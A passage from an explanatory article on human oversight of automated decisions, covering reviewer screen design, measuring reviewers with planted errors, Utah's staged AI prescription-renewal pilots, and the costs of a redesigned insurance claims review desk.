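Fixed rules can catch some of the errors that a system makes with high confidence. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the company Legion's AI system for renewing psychiatric prescriptions in Utah has to refer a patient to a clinician if it detects pregnancy, mania or thoughts of suicide. These rules apply however confident the system is, but it still has to detect the problem.

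Displaying the uncertainty may do little on its own. In one version of the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants saw a message giving the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. They did not do significantly better than participants who saw only the explanation.

Letting people adjust a forecast helps those who would otherwise reject good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. A nurse who can change a predicted stay from 17 days to 19 may be less inclined to ignore the prediction. Allowing only small changes limits the size of any mistake she introduces, but it also stops her from correcting large errors. If a patient needs 16 extra days, she must be able to make a larger change, or the limit becomes a prohibition like the one naviHealth's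 targets allegedly created.

### What overseers ask for

Reviewers have their own ideas about how to arrange their work. After the 20-minute grading exercise, Faas and colleagues put their 12 participants in four groups and asked them to discuss what had gone wrong and design a better screen on paper. The participants had all graded before, but never with AI.

Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people or with the AI itself. The lack of a clear role helps explain why so many had tried to check every answer. One participant said the layout had led her group back to its old grading habits.

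All four groups then designed ways to sort or group the answers to focus on the important ones. They suggested looking at answers with no points or full points, unusual answers, and answers from students just below the pass mark. One participant wanted to begin where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". Other suggestions included progress bars, reminders to take breaks and a shared page of funny answers.

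The researchers used a theory of what makes work satisfying to turn these ideas into twelve considerations for designers. These include whether the screen shows overseers the effect of their interventions, gives them some choice of method and keeps the workload manageable. Some of the considerations conflict with others, so they are not meant as rules. For example, showing an overseer how many answers she has not checked gives her feedback but may tempt her to grade everything again.

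Two groups removed the button for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only a button for finishing the task. This would have stopped them from regrading every answer, but it would also have let unread answers through by default. In effect, they moved themselves from in the loop to on the loop. That may be acceptable for an exam if students can query their marks before they become final, but at the claims desk it would again allow claims to be denied without anyone reading them.

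The workshops did not measure whether any of these screens helped people catch errors. That can't be assumed, because in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people did not prefer the designs that helped them most. One workshop group wanted a penguin that danced when a student gave a good answer. This might make the work less dull, but Faas and colleagues caution that a humanlike or animal-like AI can encourage people to rely on it too much.

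### Testing the reviewers and the desk

Planted errors show how often reviewers catch mistakes. The insurer takes old files whose correct outcome it knows, changes the names, and adds a wrong denial to some of them. Reviewers should know that some of their files are planted, but not which ones. A program must remove each planted file after the reviewer decides it, so that no letter goes out. Planting correct denials as well shows how often reviewers override those.

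A few planted errors are not enough to measure how often a reviewer catches mistakes. If she catches 16 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71 and 87 per cent. At 15 minutes a file, 100 planted errors take 25 hours of her time. The additional planted errors may also improve her detection rate, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are less rare.

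Planted cases are artificial, so the insurer should also have a second reviewer read some real cases without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. The sample must include denials the first reviewer accepted, because those contain the errors she missed. Suppose she accepts 85 denials a day and overrides 15, and the second reviewer finds that 10 per cent of the accepted denials were wrong and 60 per cent of the overrides were right. The first reviewer therefore corrects 9 wrong denials a day and misses 8.5, so she catches 51 per cent of the wrong denials. She also overturns 6 of the 82.5 correct ones, or 7 per cent.

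Appeals can provide useful information if someone asks which fact changed the result and whether the original reviewer could have seen it. A beneficiary advocate told MACPAC about a coding error in one state's algorithm that led to large numbers of people being denied care. As with Robodebt, reversing the decisions one by one would not have fixed the underlying error. Telling reviewers when their decisions are overturned on appeal can also help them learn, although the news may arrive months later.

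### Utah's prescriptions: from override to audit

An organisation can start by having a person approve every case and relax this oversight as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this approach with AI systems that prescribe medicines. In a pilot that began in the autumn of 2026, software from Nolla Health prescribes skin treatments for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not cover severe acne.

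Two other pilots renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Doctronic's pilot covers nearly 200 common medicines, under terms set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Legion's pilot covers psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants.

| What the doctor does | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
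|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every case before the prescription goes out | 100 patients | 250 patients | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
| Reviews every case afterwards | 500 patients, daily | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement |
| Reviews a sample afterwards | Weekly | 5–10% each month | Monthly |

Human review changes from override to audit between the first and second rows. A doctor who rejects one of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions changes what that patient receives. After those 100, prescriptions go out before a doctor reads them, so she can correct the treatment but can't prevent the error. Gaube and colleagues call the first kind of review real-time oversight, and they define systemic oversight as using lessons from many cases to repair the system and prevent future harm.

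How much the patient loses depends on the medicine. A day of the wrong acne cream is unlikely to do lasting harm, so Nolla's daily audit may be nearly as good as an override. But Doctronic's list includes apixaban, a blood thinner. In Doctronic's last stage, a patient could spend weeks on a dose that a doctor would have changed, and the chance that nobody reads the case is at least 90 per cent.

Sampling is better at finding faults that affect many people. If 10 of 1,000 renewals in a month were wrong, a 10 per cent sample would have about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 5 per cent sample about a 40 per cent chance, though the doctor would still have to recognise the error.

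People still have some chance to intervene in individual cases. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued a Doctronic renewal and can refer it to one of the company's doctors. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and the software must refer a case if, for example, pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Doctronic's software asks about side effects, other medicines and recent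 changes in health, so part of the dispute is whether software can carry out the reassessment.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a clinician was still authorising every prescription, so this record is weak evidence of how safe the later stages would be.

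Legion's agreement rate is a weak test of whether to relax oversight. To pass the first stage, its doctors can disagree with at most 4 of the 250 requests. A doctor who approves every request without reading it would help the system pass. Real reviewers also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that in the Doctronic pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The state could make the test stronger by planting unsafe renewals and having doctors record their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

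The early stages are also so short that even a perfect reviewer might find no unsafe prescriptions. If 1 per cent of a system's prescriptions are unsafe, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 100 include none, and an 8 per cent chance that the first 250 include none.

### Whether any savings are left

For some services, all this checking would cancel the savings that justified automation. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a doctor costs $200 an hour, $4 covers 72 seconds of her time, and a five-minute review costs about $17. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). At these prices, companies probably can't afford to have a doctor read every case indefinitely, so they have a strong reason to reach the later stages.

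The objection is weaker for insurers, because most of their savings come from paying claims automatically. If the software pays 94 per cent of claims automatically, as Cigna said of PxDx, 100 proposed denials a day come from about 1,670 claims. Reviewing every claim for 15 minutes would take 417 hours. Reviewing only the proposed denials would take 25 hours, so the software would still remove 94 per cent of the reading.

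If even 25 hours of reading costs the insurer more than the denials save, it has the same honest options as Cigna. It can pay the claims or, where the law allows, automate the denials openly.

### The claims desk, redesigned

At the original claims desk, 10 of the day's 100 proposed denials were wrong, and the one reviewer could properly read only 32 of the 100. A redesign could start by removing the denials that aren't worth reviewing. Suppose 40 of the 100 are for bills under $100, averaging $60, and the insurer decides to pay them. That leaves 60 denials, 6 of them wrong if errors are evenly spread.

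The insurer holds the letters for these 60 claims until a reviewer decides, and approves any claim that reaches its deadline unread. The reviewer first sees the medical record and a list of documents the software did not read. She records her view and one fact that supports it, then sees the software's reason and makes a decision that no later program can change. This takes 17 minutes, including two for recording and comparing views. Four reviewers share the work, and the insurer appraises them on planted cases and second readings, not on speed or agreement.

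| Daily work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Real files | 60 × 17 minutes | 17.0 |
| Planted files | 6 × 17 minutes | 1.7 |
| Second readings | 4 × 15 minutes | 1.0 |
| Feedback, including lost appeals | 4 reviewers × 30 minutes | 2.0 |
| Total | | 21.7 |

With an hour's break each, four reviewers have 28 hours in total, which leaves 6.3 spare hours for difficult files. If one is ill, the other three have 21 hours for about 21.2 hours of work, so a file or two may wait until the next day. Mixing in 20 claims that the software would have paid, to make its answer harder to guess, would take another 5.7 hours, which is almost all of the spare time.

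We can compare the two desks by assuming that anyone who reads a file properly catches 80 per cent of wrong denials and overturns 5 per cent of correct ones. The planted cases would show whether these rates are accurate.

| Per day | Old desk | New desk |
|---|---|---|
| Paid staff hours | 8 | 32 |
| Wrong denials sent to patients | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Payments the insurer did not owe | 1.4 | 38.7 (36 of them under $100) |

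At $200 an hour, the new desk costs $6,400 a day, four times as much as the old one. It upholds about 51 correct denials, so it costs less than paying all the claims if those denials save more than about $125 each on average. Denying a few unnecessary days in a nursing home would easily save that much, but denying a blood test often would not. Reviewing the 40 small bills as well would cost $3,200 a day for two more reviewers and avoid about $2,160 in payments the insurer did not owe.

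These figures hold only while 10 per cent of the denials are wrong. If better software left one wrong denial among the 60, the reviewers would correct an average of 0.8 wrong denials a day and add about 3 payments the insurer did not owe. The insurer would then have to decide whether sparing one patient a wrong denial is worth 3.7 such payments.
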